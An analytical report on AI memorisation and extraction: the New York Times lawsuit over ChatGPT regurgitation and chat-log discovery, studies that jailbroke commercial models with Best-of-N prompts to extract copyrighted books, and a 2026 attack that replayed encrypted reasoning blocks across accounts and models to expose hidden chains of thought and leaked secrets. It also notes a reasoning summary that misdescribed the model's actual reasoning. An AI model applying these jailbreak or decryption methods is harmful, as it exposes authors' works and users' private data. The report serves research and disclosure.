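OpenAI first responded in a January 2024 blog post, where it called regurgitation, the reproduction of training text, a "rare bug" (Rachel Metz, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’*, 2024). In February it asked the court to dismiss parts of the case, alleging that the Times "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get "highly anomalous results". It also accused the Times of using deceptive prompts, in breach of OpenAI's terms of use, to exploit a bug that OpenAI had promised to address. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) quotes the passage. The Times replied that OpenAI was treating the detection of its own theft as wrongdoing.

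In March 2026, OpenAI asked to question the consultant who had worked on Exhibit J for the Times and to see the prompts and outputs behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI had given the court a figure for the number of attempts two years earlier, but it was still seeking the full record of them.

OpenAI may have taken its number from its own logs. The News Plaintiffs (2026), who are the Times and four other news groups, write that OpenAI searched its API logs for the Exhibit J examples shortly after the Times sued. They also allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all of its API logs. If both are true, the Times's records may be the only way left to check the number.

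Even a correct number would be hard to interpret without the prompts. If the consultant tried tens of thousands of articles once each, 100 successes would suggest that GPT-4 had memorised a small share of them and recited those readily. If the consultant tried the same few hundred articles repeatedly, the successes could be due to chance.

OpenAI's page about the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, lists rulings but does not describe any of them as deciding the hacking charge. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed. At that stage a court asks whether the claims would be valid if the alleged facts were true, so Stein did not need to decide how the Times had obtained its examples.

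The April opinion made exact wording more important. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes Stein as holding that two works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. A ChatGPT summary of the facts in a Times article is therefore not legally a copy of the article, and much of the later evidence concerns text reproduced word for word.

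### Permission and capability

OpenAI's hacking charge against the Times mixes three questions: whether the model can reproduce Times articles, how often ordinary users get them, and whether OpenAI's rules permitted the testing.

Whether the testing was permitted depends on OpenAI's terms in 2023 and on what the consultant did. The terms' ban on automated data extraction might cover tens of thousands of prompts if the consultant used a program to send them. A breach might give OpenAI grounds to close an account or make a legal claim, but it would not make the outputs less genuine.

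Proving capability takes the least evidence, because one authentic example is enough to show that the model could produce that text. OpenAI accepted that its product had produced the outputs when it called them anomalous and blamed a bug. The number of attempts affects how easily someone could get an article, and how many articles the model had memorised is a separate question. Experts for both sides have since tested this on a larger scale, and OpenAI summarises their results in its 2026 brief.

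| Who ran the test | What they did | What the models reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and collected over 68,000 outputs | Nothing |
| OpenAI's expert | Sent over 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 articles, one from each news outlet | On average 2.3% of the text |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis | Sent over 250 million prompts, using non-public models and settings available only through the API | Parts of under 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

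These figures confirm that regurgitation happens, although OpenAI presents them as proof that it is hard to force. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works. If most of those works belong to the three groups that ran the largest test, 2.6% could be as many as 280,000 articles. OpenAI calls 250 million prompts extreme, but that is only about 23 per work.

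The averages also don't show how the recited text was distributed across articles. A 2.3% average over 19 articles could mean that the model recited a little of each, or 44% of one and nothing of the other 18. The difference matters because copyright protects each article separately.

The tests with randomly chosen articles address a different claim from the one in Exhibit J. Over 95% of the Times works in the case predate OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds predate 1981, so a random selection contains mostly old articles. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears often on the web. The random tests are therefore good evidence about a typical article in the archive, but they don't contradict the 100 examples that the Times picked because they worked.

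The lawsuit also let the publishers' experts test models that OpenAI doesn't offer to the public, access that the researchers in the earlier cases lacked. A court order may be one of the few ways for outsiders to get access to re-test a closed model after it has changed.

OpenAI had also tested its own models. The News Plaintiffs describe an effort called Project Giraffe, in which OpenAI built tools to search its training data for Times content and ran evaluations related to regurgitation, some in May and June 2023. The results are blacked out in the public version of their filing. OpenAI told the court that the work addressed a question different from the publishers' but closely related to it.

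### From attack transcripts to usage records

Exhibit J and the experts' prompts can't show how often ordinary users get articles, because the testers chose what to ask. The publishers wanted OpenAI's logs of real conversations to find that out.

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep the relevant logs. OpenAI answered that it could not isolate the conversations that mentioned their content. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including chats that users had chosen to delete. Judge Stein kept the order in place in June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025). OpenAI says it has since restored users' control over their chats.

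OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion chats. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million with personal details removed. OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample and offered to search it for matching text instead, as it explained to Wang in a November 2025 letter.

OpenAI objected mainly on privacy grounds, because almost all of the chats belonged to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In its appeal to Stein that month, it argued that the publishers wanted to show that ChatGPT was "capable" of reciting articles, and that at most 1,200 of the 20 million chats (0.006%) might bear on that. This is a fair objection if the question is whether ChatGPT can recite articles. But measuring how often it does so requires a random sample, and most chats in any random sample will be about something else.

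A text search by OpenAI might have given the same count of exact copies, but the publishers would have had to trust it and could not have looked for near-copies it missed. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Wang also found that chats without any of the publishers' text were relevant. Those chats could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with news articles, which matters to the defence of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

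On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, holding that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the chats' relevance (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026).

OpenAI had delivered a first version in December, in which an AI tool had made 19 billion redactions, an average of over a thousand for each of the 15.4 million chats affected. Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

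In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million chats. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The chats record how ChatGPT answered real users before the filter, and nobody can send new prompts to that version now.

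### What 20 million chats can show

OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' articles in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. Experts for the Times and the Daily News papers found nearly the same rate. If the sample is random, the true average is probably between 15 and 36 per 20 million chats. The longest passages OpenAI mentions are 29 and 43 words.

Other publishers' experts reported lower rates, but not all the figures are comparable. OpenAI cites a rate of 0.000002% for The Intercept, which can't be a share of this sample because it would be less than half a chat in 20 million.

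So exact copying was rare in these chats, but the total number of copies could still be large. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of chats, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). At the rate OpenAI's expert found, every ten billion chats would contain about 12,000 copies.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as a copy. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Microsoft searched 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot assistant for text from the publishers. Microsoft found that 59,545 of them, or 0.7%, shared a run of at least 16 words with news content, but only 24 responses met a stricter standard. A run of 16 words may be a quotation from a public figure, and Copilot can also quote web pages it has just opened, so the higher figure doesn't measure memorisation. But a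 strict standard misses articles that a model reproduces with small changes, and the Times's complaint was about near-verbatim copies.

The News Plaintiffs argue that the sample isn't representative. They allege that OpenAI allowed about 5% of the selected chats to be deleted despite the May order and then replaced them, and that it replaced another 731,402 chats because of a processing error. They put the total replaced at 10%, though the two amounts add up to about 9%.

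The replacements probably don't matter much for exact copying. If two million chats were lost and the true total was 240 copies instead of 24, the lost chats would have contained about 80 times as many copies per chat as the rest. People who delete their chats may use ChatGPT differently, but a gap that large seems unlikely.

The remaining redactions could matter more. The News Plaintiffs report that these cover their names and web domains, among other things, and have hampered their searches. News stories contain many names, so masking them could also break a copied passage into pieces too short to count.

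The sample covers consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI looked for the Exhibit J examples in its API logs, which suggests that the Times made them through the API. If so, similar outputs that API customers received would not appear in the sample.

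The sample also spans two years in which OpenAI changed its models. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI built a filter against regurgitation after the Times sued. If OpenAI switched that filter on before November 2024, its expert's single rate combines chats from before and after the change. Separate rates for the two periods would be more informative, because they could show how much the filter reduced regurgitation.

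The logs are much weaker evidence about capability. A copied article in a chat is some evidence that the model can reproduce it, if the user didn't paste it in and ChatGPT didn't fetch it from the web. The absence of a copy proves little, because the model may never have received a prompt that would produce one. Few people prompt ChatGPT with the opening sentence of a 1970s news report, so a model that had memorised every such article could still produce almost no copies in 20 million ordinary chats.

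### The case in late 2026

In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding and deleting evidence. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats, and to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The motion appears to be pending still. If the court grants it, the resulting legal finding about how often ChatGPT reproduces articles will be a penalty and won't be based on any measurement.

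On 4 September, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked Stein to decide central issues without a trial. Rijo reported that Stein had not ruled by 2 November. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the publishers' request covers only the use of their articles in training. Stein could therefore rule on it without deciding whether Exhibit J represents ordinary use.

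OpenAI cites the rarity of copying to argue that training is fair use. It points out that the publishers' experts extracted less than 4.4% of an article on average, whereas experts in the earlier Google Books case, which Google won, could extract 16% of a book. But the 16% came from a display that Google had designed to limit what readers could see. OpenAI's figure is an average across articles that its models had memorised to very different degrees, so it could include some articles that the models reproduced at length.

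## Books extracted from four commercial models, 2025–2026

The longest copied passages that OpenAI mentions from the 20 million chats in the New York Times case are a few dozen words long. In August and September 2025, four researchers extracted much longer passages from commercial models, including nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had picked most of their books from an earlier study of open-weight models. Anthropic shut off Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its API in February 2026, within weeks of the researchers' paper, probably for unrelated reasons.

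### What Llama 3.1 70B had memorised

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training.

The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position they took 100 tokens of text, gave the model the first 50 and computed the probability that it would write exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of 50 token probabilities, so even if each token had a 90% chance, the passage would have a chance of only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. They didn't need to make repeated attempts, because anyone with the weights can calculate the probability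 directly.

By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book when given only the first few words of its first chapter.

That result didn't show that a customer could get the same book from a commercial chatbot. Cooper and colleagues had tested only models that continue whatever text they receive, without the chat training and filters that had held back memorised text in ChatGPT. They had also copied out the whole book using beam search, which keeps several possible continuations at each step and compares their probabilities. The commercial APIs in the later study didn't offer beam search.

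In June 2025, two US judges ruled in separate cases against Anthropic and Meta that training on books could be fair use. Both judges noted that the authors who sued had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books.

### From Llama's books to commercial products

Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper, Sanmi Koyejo and Percy Liang looked for such evidence in *Extracting books from production language models*. They tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They chose most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, using an open model to predict what closed ones had memorised. This was sensible on a limited budget, but it makes the results weak evidence about a typical book. The study also included too few other books to show how much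 this selection method helped.

In the first phase, the team gave a model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini and Grok complied, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so for those two the team used a simple jailbreak called Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered versions of a request until the model complies with one. If the reply reproduced, in one unbroken run, at least 60% of the text that came next in the book, the team moved to the second phase and repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book. They stopped when the model refused, its output marked the end of the book, an error ended the run, or they reached a fixed limit on requests.

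A long copy made this way contains small errors, so a test for exact matches would break it into pieces. The team instead devised a score called near-verbatim recall. Their software finds runs of words that appear in both the book and the output in the same order, then merges and filters them in two passes. The first pass joins runs up to two words apart and drops anything under 20 words. The second joins runs up to ten words apart and drops anything under 100 words.

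Suppose a model is asked for a 1,000-word story. It outputs 60 correct words in a row, one wrong word, and then 50 more correct words. Elsewhere it has isolated runs of 80 and 15 correct words. The software joins the runs of 60 and 50 into a 110-word passage, without counting the wrong word. It drops the 15-word run on the first pass and the 80-word run on the second. Near-verbatim recall is 110 out of 1,000, or 11%, although the model reproduced 205 words of the story. The score is deliberately strict because a short match may be a coincidence.

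### The results for Harry Potter

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

No model would write thousands of words of a particular novel by chance, so the passages are strong evidence of memorisation. As a control, the team also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the companies had finished collecting training data for these models, and none of the four models got past the first phase. That is the expected result if extraction depends on memorisation, although one book is a small control.

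The Harry Potter extraction was among the most successful. Researchers also extracted more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude, though the last two are out of copyright. Most experiments on copyrighted books, each pairing one book with one model, recovered 10% or less. That can still be a lot of text when the book is long. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok came to about 3,700 words.

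The team rightly warn against using these figures to rank the models. They tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. For Gemini, they chose the settings by testing several on Harry Potter itself, so 76.8% is close to a best case.

GPT-4.1 scored 4.0% mainly because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, although an identical request sometimes succeeded after a delay. The team recovered more text when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. Through the ChatGPT website they got the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they could not reliably do through the API. The low score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.1 had memorised less than the others.

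The description "no jailbreak" also needs some qualification for Gemini. In early trials, Gemini began returning empty replies with a link to documentation about its guardrail against reciting copyrighted text. The team got past this by changing a setting and rewording their request. Even so, a company would find it harder to call the Gemini and Grok results hacking than the Claude result, which took 258 scrambled requests.

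### Notice to four companies

On 9 September 2025, the team told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about their findings and their plan to publish after 90 days. All but xAI acknowledged the report. The paper's account of the disclosure mentions no fix by any of the four. On 29 November, the team noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in the Claude app. On 9 December, when the 90 days were up, they found that the procedure still worked on "some of the systems" they had evaluated.

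They don't name those systems, so readers can't tell whether a particular company had blocked the attack. A list of which models still produced text and which refused would have provided a dated re-test of four products three months after their developers learned of the problem.

The experiments ran until mid-September, so some may have taken place in the few days after the companies received the report. A silent patch in that time could have lowered a score, though the results show no sign of one.

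### Why Claude 3.7 Sonnet disappeared

The disclosure dates alone don't establish that Anthropic withdrew the model because of the report. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company announced the retirement on 28 October 2025, seven weeks after the team's notice, and kept the model running on its API until 19 February 2026.

The model stayed open to API customers for another 16 weeks, which is the best argument against the guess that the company retired it to stop people from copying novels out of it. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* lists an even later shutdown date for existing customers, 11 May 2026.

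The timing of the retirements was also ordinary. Anthropic removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its API exactly a year after the date in the model's snapshot name. Claude Opus 4.1 also lasted exactly a year, and the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet snapshot lasted a year and six days. Anthropic had announced the retirement of the 3.5 models in August 2025, before the team reported anything. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of select Copilot models from Claude, OpenAI, and Gemini* (2025) listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for removal in October, along with Claude Opus 4 and several OpenAI models, none of which the team had tested. GitHub described the removals as regular replacement of older models with more capable ones.

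Anthropic has also given a general reason for retiring models. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), published a week after the retirement notice, explains that the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in proportion to their number. The report may still have played a part in the decision, but the retirement is not evidence that Anthropic was responding to it.

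Whatever the motive, outsiders can no longer check the 95.8% on Anthropic's API. The paper came out in January 2026, which left them at most seven weeks to repeat the test before requests to the model began returning an error. A silent patch would have done less damage to the evidence, because researchers could at least have tried new prompts on the patched model, as Dropbox did with repeated words.

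Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models restricts research on them. It has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and it hopes to make old models available again. A re-test is therefore still possible in principle, but only if Anthropic agrees. Anthropic's promise does not cover the filters that surrounded the model in 2025, so a restored Claude 3.7 Sonnet could still behave differently from the product the team tested.

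The procedure can't be repeated exactly on newer Claude models, because the team set the temperature to zero for every model. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the latest version of its API in October 2026, and older versions accept only the default value for its newer models. A researcher who got a different result couldn't be sure whether it came from the model or from the extra randomness.

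The team used dated snapshots of Claude and GPT-4.1, but accessed the other two models as "gemini-2.5-pro" and "grok-3". Because these names carry no date, a later test using either one might reach a different model.

### The dispute over a follow-up study

Lawyers care about extraction partly because it bears on whether the model is an unlawful copy. A German court ruled in November 2025, in a case about song lyrics, that a model can be one. OpenAI has appealed. In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), Mark Lemley, who worked on the Llama study and has represented Meta in AI copyright cases, is unsure whether a model "contains" a book or only instructions for recreating it on request. If judges decide that it contains the book, authors could ask them to order the model's destruction. That would make it impossible to replicate the extraction, unless the court had a copy kept as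 evidence.

Would-be plaintiffs have shown particular interest in a later and more dramatic study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose, then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books excluded from the fine-tuning. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

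Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this headline figure is invalid. Cooper co-wrote both earlier book studies and objected publicly after actual and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the new one in court. The figure counts any run of five or more words that matches the book, pooled over 100 answers for every passage, a threshold far below the usual 50-token minimum. The summaries also gave the models names, events and distinctive phrases from the passages, in order, so a capable model could produce some matching five-word runs without having memorised anything.

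Cooper most wanted the same test on books published after the models were trained, which would show how high the score goes when memorisation is impossible. The closest comparison in the study is a model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on machine-written stories instead of real books. It scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest matching run was 18 words, so the same score on another book could be very weak evidence of memorisation.

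Cooper also complained that the study didn't give the lengths of the matches. A version of the paper now gives them, and they support both sides. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Roughly 3% of the average book was therefore in runs of 50 or more, compared with a headline average of 49%. But such runs covered much more of a few books, including 69% of *Coraline* with GPT-4o and 42% of *Sapiens* with Gemini. If those are unbroken runs from single answers, as the description suggests, they are solid evidence of large-scale extraction.

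Cooper estimates that generating the text for GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 a book. Ahmed and colleagues paid a similar amount for one book, Harry Potter, from Claude, but they got most of it in order. The fine-tuned models produced scattered fragments, which couldn't be put in order without a copy of the book.

Liu and colleagues also found that books that scored high on one model nearly always scored high on the other two, with correlations of at least 0.90. This fits the idea that researchers can use an open-weight model to predict what a closed one has memorised. However, some books may be easier to guess from a summary, which would also raise the correlation.

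The other finding concerns Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released both with and without chat training. The version without chat training produced passages of up to 2,680 words from the books tested. Chat training suppressed nearly all of this output, and fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami brought most of it back. The smaller Llama 2 had behaved the same way in the earlier fine-tuning study.

### What the published texts preserve

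Ahmed and colleagues released two complete comparisons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output with the original books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, both of which are in the public domain. Each comparison marks every word that Claude left out or added, so anyone can check it and recalculate the score. The comparisons also show faults that the score does not reflect. Claude's *Gatsby* scored 97.5%, but the output repeats long stretches of text, so a reader would not mistake it for a clean copy.

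Copyright kept the team from doing the same for the results that matter most in court. For Harry Potter, the project page of *Extracting books from production language models* shows only a sample of the output, so outsiders can't recalculate the 95.8% from what is public. If the team kept the full output, a court could order it produced under seal, or the team could show it privately to other researchers.

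The comparisons can't prove that Claude wrote the text either, since anyone with a copy of *Frankenstein* could make a convincing fake. The claim is believable because the team reported it to Anthropic in September 2025, while the company could still run the test itself, and recorded the snapshot name, settings and stopping rules. Nothing in the disclosure record suggests that Anthropic disputed the result.

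Readers have to take much less on trust with the Llama extraction. Cooper and colleagues used a method with no randomness on weights that Meta can't recall, so anyone with enough computing power can prompt Llama 3.1 70B with the opening words of Harry Potter and compare the output with the book.

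## Hidden reasoning: account warnings in 2024, unannounced fixes in 2026

When OpenAI released its o1 models in September 2024, it hid the reasoning the models write before answering and warned users who tried to see it that they might lose access. In July 2026, researchers exploited the same flaw in closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to recover their hidden reasoning. By the time the researchers published in August, the attack had stopped working on all three companies' models.

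### Why developers hide the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its steps in a chain of thought, which usually contains more detail than the answer, including facts from the user's files and ideas the model tried and dropped.

A model's hidden reasoning is commercially valuable because a company training its own model gains more from a rival's reasoning steps than from its answers alone. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which other researchers fine-tuned a small open-weight Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The model scored 68.4% on a mathematics test. It scored 76.0% when the researchers added reasoning they had reconstructed from the answers and OpenAI's summaries. The real reasoning would presumably help more. Developers believe that rivals are already copying them. Anthropic accused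 three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of sending Claude 16 million queries from more than 24,000 fake accounts, according to Futurism's *Pointing Fingers*.

Another reason is safety monitoring. Developers read the reasoning for signs that a model is misbehaving. Training the model to keep this text harmless might teach it to leave out its real plans, so developers have a reason to avoid such training. Without it, the reasoning may contain dangerous information that the model withholds from its answer. In one test by Panfilov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 told carmakers how to prevent theft, while its hidden reasoning discussed the weaknesses that thieves exploit.

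The reasoning can also repeat passwords, personal details or confidential instructions. Hiding it keeps these from a stranger using a company's chatbot. But it also stops customers from seeing what private data has ended up in their own records.

Hiding the reasoning also takes away a way for users to check the model. Drew reported in *Will Chains of Thought Stay Readable for Long?* that Google faced a backlash when it followed OpenAI and Anthropic in showing only summaries. These summaries can mislead users. For one competition problem, Claude's summary described working steadily through the geometry, but the reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues recovered began with the answer.

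### The o1 warnings

In September 2024, Landymore reported in Futurism's *OpenAI threatening to ban users for asking strawberry about its reasoning* that OpenAI was emailing users who tried to get o1 to reveal how it reasons. OpenAI accused them of "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and warned that further violations "may result in loss of access to GPT-4o with Reasoning", its internal name for o1.

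80 Level named two people who described the emails publicly, Marco Figueroa of Mozilla and a Twitter user called Thebes. Figueroa objected to being put "on the get banned list" for his jailbreaks, telling OpenAI "we are researching for good". By his own account he had been trying to get past safeguards, so the rule did cover him. The rule fits less well with a complaint from 13 September, when a user wrote that any prompt containing the words "reasoning trace" triggered the warning. If so, OpenAI was probably using an automated filter that reacted to wording, much as ChatGPT had flagged requests to repeat a word in December 2023.

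In the email, OpenAI threatened to cut off access to one family of models, not the whole account, though headlines referred to bans. It is not established whether OpenAI carried out the threat against anyone.

Account sanctions don't change the model, so anyone whose account is still open can keep testing. The threat of sanctions most affects people like Figueroa, who test under their own names and, without a promise of safe harbour, have only the developer's goodwill to rely on. It matters less to a company with thousands of fake accounts, which can lose some and continue.

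By 2026 Anthropic had made its equivalent rule easier to see. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Fable 5 has since 9 June used the label "reasoning_extraction" for requests it blocks under the terms against reverse engineering and duplicating outputs, so testers can tell these refusals from others. In September, Anthropic resumed charging for these refusals, saying that few of them were mistakes.

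### Green's report in May 2026

A developer's API often keeps no record of a conversation between messages, so the customer's program must resend the whole conversation each time. The API also gives the program the model's reasoning in an encrypted block, which the program can't read but sends back with the next message so that the model can pick up its earlier reasoning.

The cryptographer Matthew Green came across these blocks in an error message while setting up an AI agent, and spent a weekend studying them. Green (2026) reports in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that the APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic rejected any block he had altered, but accepted unaltered blocks in other conversations and even in other customers' accounts. He concluded that each company was probably using one key for all its customers.

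Green did not yet have a way to read the blocks. The model usually accepted a replayed block without revealing what it contained. In one case, GPT-5.5 produced a social security number that it had reasoned about in a different account. But when Green instructed the model not to reveal information, it mostly complied, even after the replay. He told readers to keep their expectations low and hoped that someone else would develop the idea further.

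The companies' tools also limited Green's work. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped until he uploaded pictures of his driving licence to a site that vets security researchers. Later, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both refused to help him extract confidential information, and he finished with Kimi 2.6, a Chinese model. The identity check was milder than the threat of 2024, but it would have stopped a researcher who needed to stay anonymous.

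Green reported his findings through OpenAI's and Anthropic's bug bounty programmes. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them, and by the time he sent his scripts it was too late. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications, but that it might warn application developers in its documentation. Panfilov and colleagues later wrote that "the providers" had acknowledged no security implications, but by Green's account only Anthropic gave that answer. He doesn't mention contacting Google.

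Green called Anthropic's decision fine given the evidence he had, but still urged both companies to make the blocks unusable in other sessions and accounts. Portable blocks have legitimate uses, such as switching models mid-conversation. When blocks from one cloud platform began failing on another in January 2026, Anthropic treated it as an outage and posted updates in *Elevated errors* (2026) roughly every hour until it was fixed.

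### From replayed blocks to readable reasoning

Panfilov and colleagues tested all three companies' APIs in early July. They found that most of a company's models could read one another's encrypted reasoning, even from another customer's session. An attacker could therefore use a cheaper model with weaker safeguards to extract a stronger model's reasoning without defeating the stronger model's protections.

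The researchers could not compare the recovered text with the original, so they compared lengths. The APIs report how many tokens of reasoning a model has written, because customers pay for them. In Panfilov and colleagues' blog post, written by Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Snyk, the median ratio of recovered to reported length is 1.00 for each company, across 120 programming problems per model. Between 82% and 89% of the texts were within 5% of the reported length. A matching length does not rule out a loose paraphrase, but some recovered texts also contained working details, such as access keys, that appeared nowhere in what the researchers had sent and that a model could hardly have guessed.

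The privacy finding came from records of AI agents at work, which developers often publish in full, including the encrypted blocks. The researchers collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models, and decoded 315,320 blocks. They found 182 credentials and 367 items of personal information.

Some of these came from benchmark runs, in which the agent works for an invented person. Real users' sessions yielded 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. Users sometimes caused the leak by asking an agent to clean up a session before publication, because the model's hidden reasoning then listed the secrets it had to remove.

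But of the 704 private items the researchers decoded from real users' sessions, 640 also appeared in the visible conversation, where anyone could read them. The flaw itself exposed the other 64. The users affected by it could do the least about the exposure, because they could not see what they were publishing.

The result also agrees with earlier research on models with visible reasoning. In both those models and the closed ones, the reasoning repeats private data that the answer leaves out.

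Nobody outside the companies can repeat the count. An AI model decided which items were private, and the researchers responsibly deleted the secrets as soon as they had totals. Any blocks still online are useless to outsiders without a working attack. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the keys and could check the figures for their own models.

### What is known of the fixes

Panfilov and colleagues make three claims of varying strength about the outcome. In the section on disclosure, they write that all the companies acknowledged receiving the report and that "subsequently we were unable to launch the same attacks". In the reproducibility statement, they go further and attribute this failure to changes the companies made after the disclosure. In the blog post, they add that the companies "largely" solved the problem by tying each block to the conversation and the model that produced it.

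The first version is the researchers' own observation and covers the same attacks, not variants of them. The disclosure section gives no dates or number of attempts. The other two versions may rest on what the companies told the researchers, but neither the paper's main text nor the blog post quotes a company. In an 11 August post about the paper, Willison (2026) inferred from the first sentence alone that the flaw "has now been fixed". OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, is a dated record of the flaw, but it is an AI-generated summary, not a technical advisory.

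For OpenAI and Google, the evidence of a fix is the researchers' report that the attack stopped working. Anthropic has disclosed more, though mostly about later models.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 May | Green publishes his post |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, with the new refusal label for attempts to extract reasoning |
| Early July | The attack works at all three companies, but other Claude models can't read Fable 5's blocks |
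| By 11 August | The paper is public, and the attack no longer works |
| 1 September | Anthropic announces that Fable 5.1 will reject a block from a newly opened account if anything earlier in the conversation has changed |
| 28 September | Anthropic announces that blocks from Sonnet 5.5 work only in the account that produced them, or a linked one |
| 9 November | Anthropic applies the conversation check to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

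The attack stopped working between 2 July and 27 August. Anthropic's release notes for that period have no entry about checking these blocks, so, judging by the notes alone, whatever Anthropic changed was a silent patch.

Anthropic explained the later changes in a help page, *Preserved thinking*. The page acknowledges that by editing the conversation before a block, "a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning", which confirms the general kind of flaw. It gives distillation as the main reason for the change. For the account restriction, it also mentions that a leaked transcript could expose private information.

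But these measures don't explain what happened in August. The researchers' main example used Claude Haiku 4.5 to recover the reasoning of Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, also called *Preserved thinking*, those two models can still read each other's blocks. The account restriction doesn't cover them either. The documentation contradicts the blog post's statement that a block now works only for the model that produced it, at least for the Claude models the researchers attacked.

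Something else must have stopped the attack on those models. It may have been a filter, since Anthropic's help page lists improved classifiers against distillation among its other defences, or extra training that makes Haiku refuse. Either would be easier to get around than a cryptographic check. Dropbox, for example, got around OpenAI's filter for repeated words. Panfilov and colleagues also point out that a model must read its earlier reasoning to use it, so encryption alone can't guarantee that the model will keep it secret.

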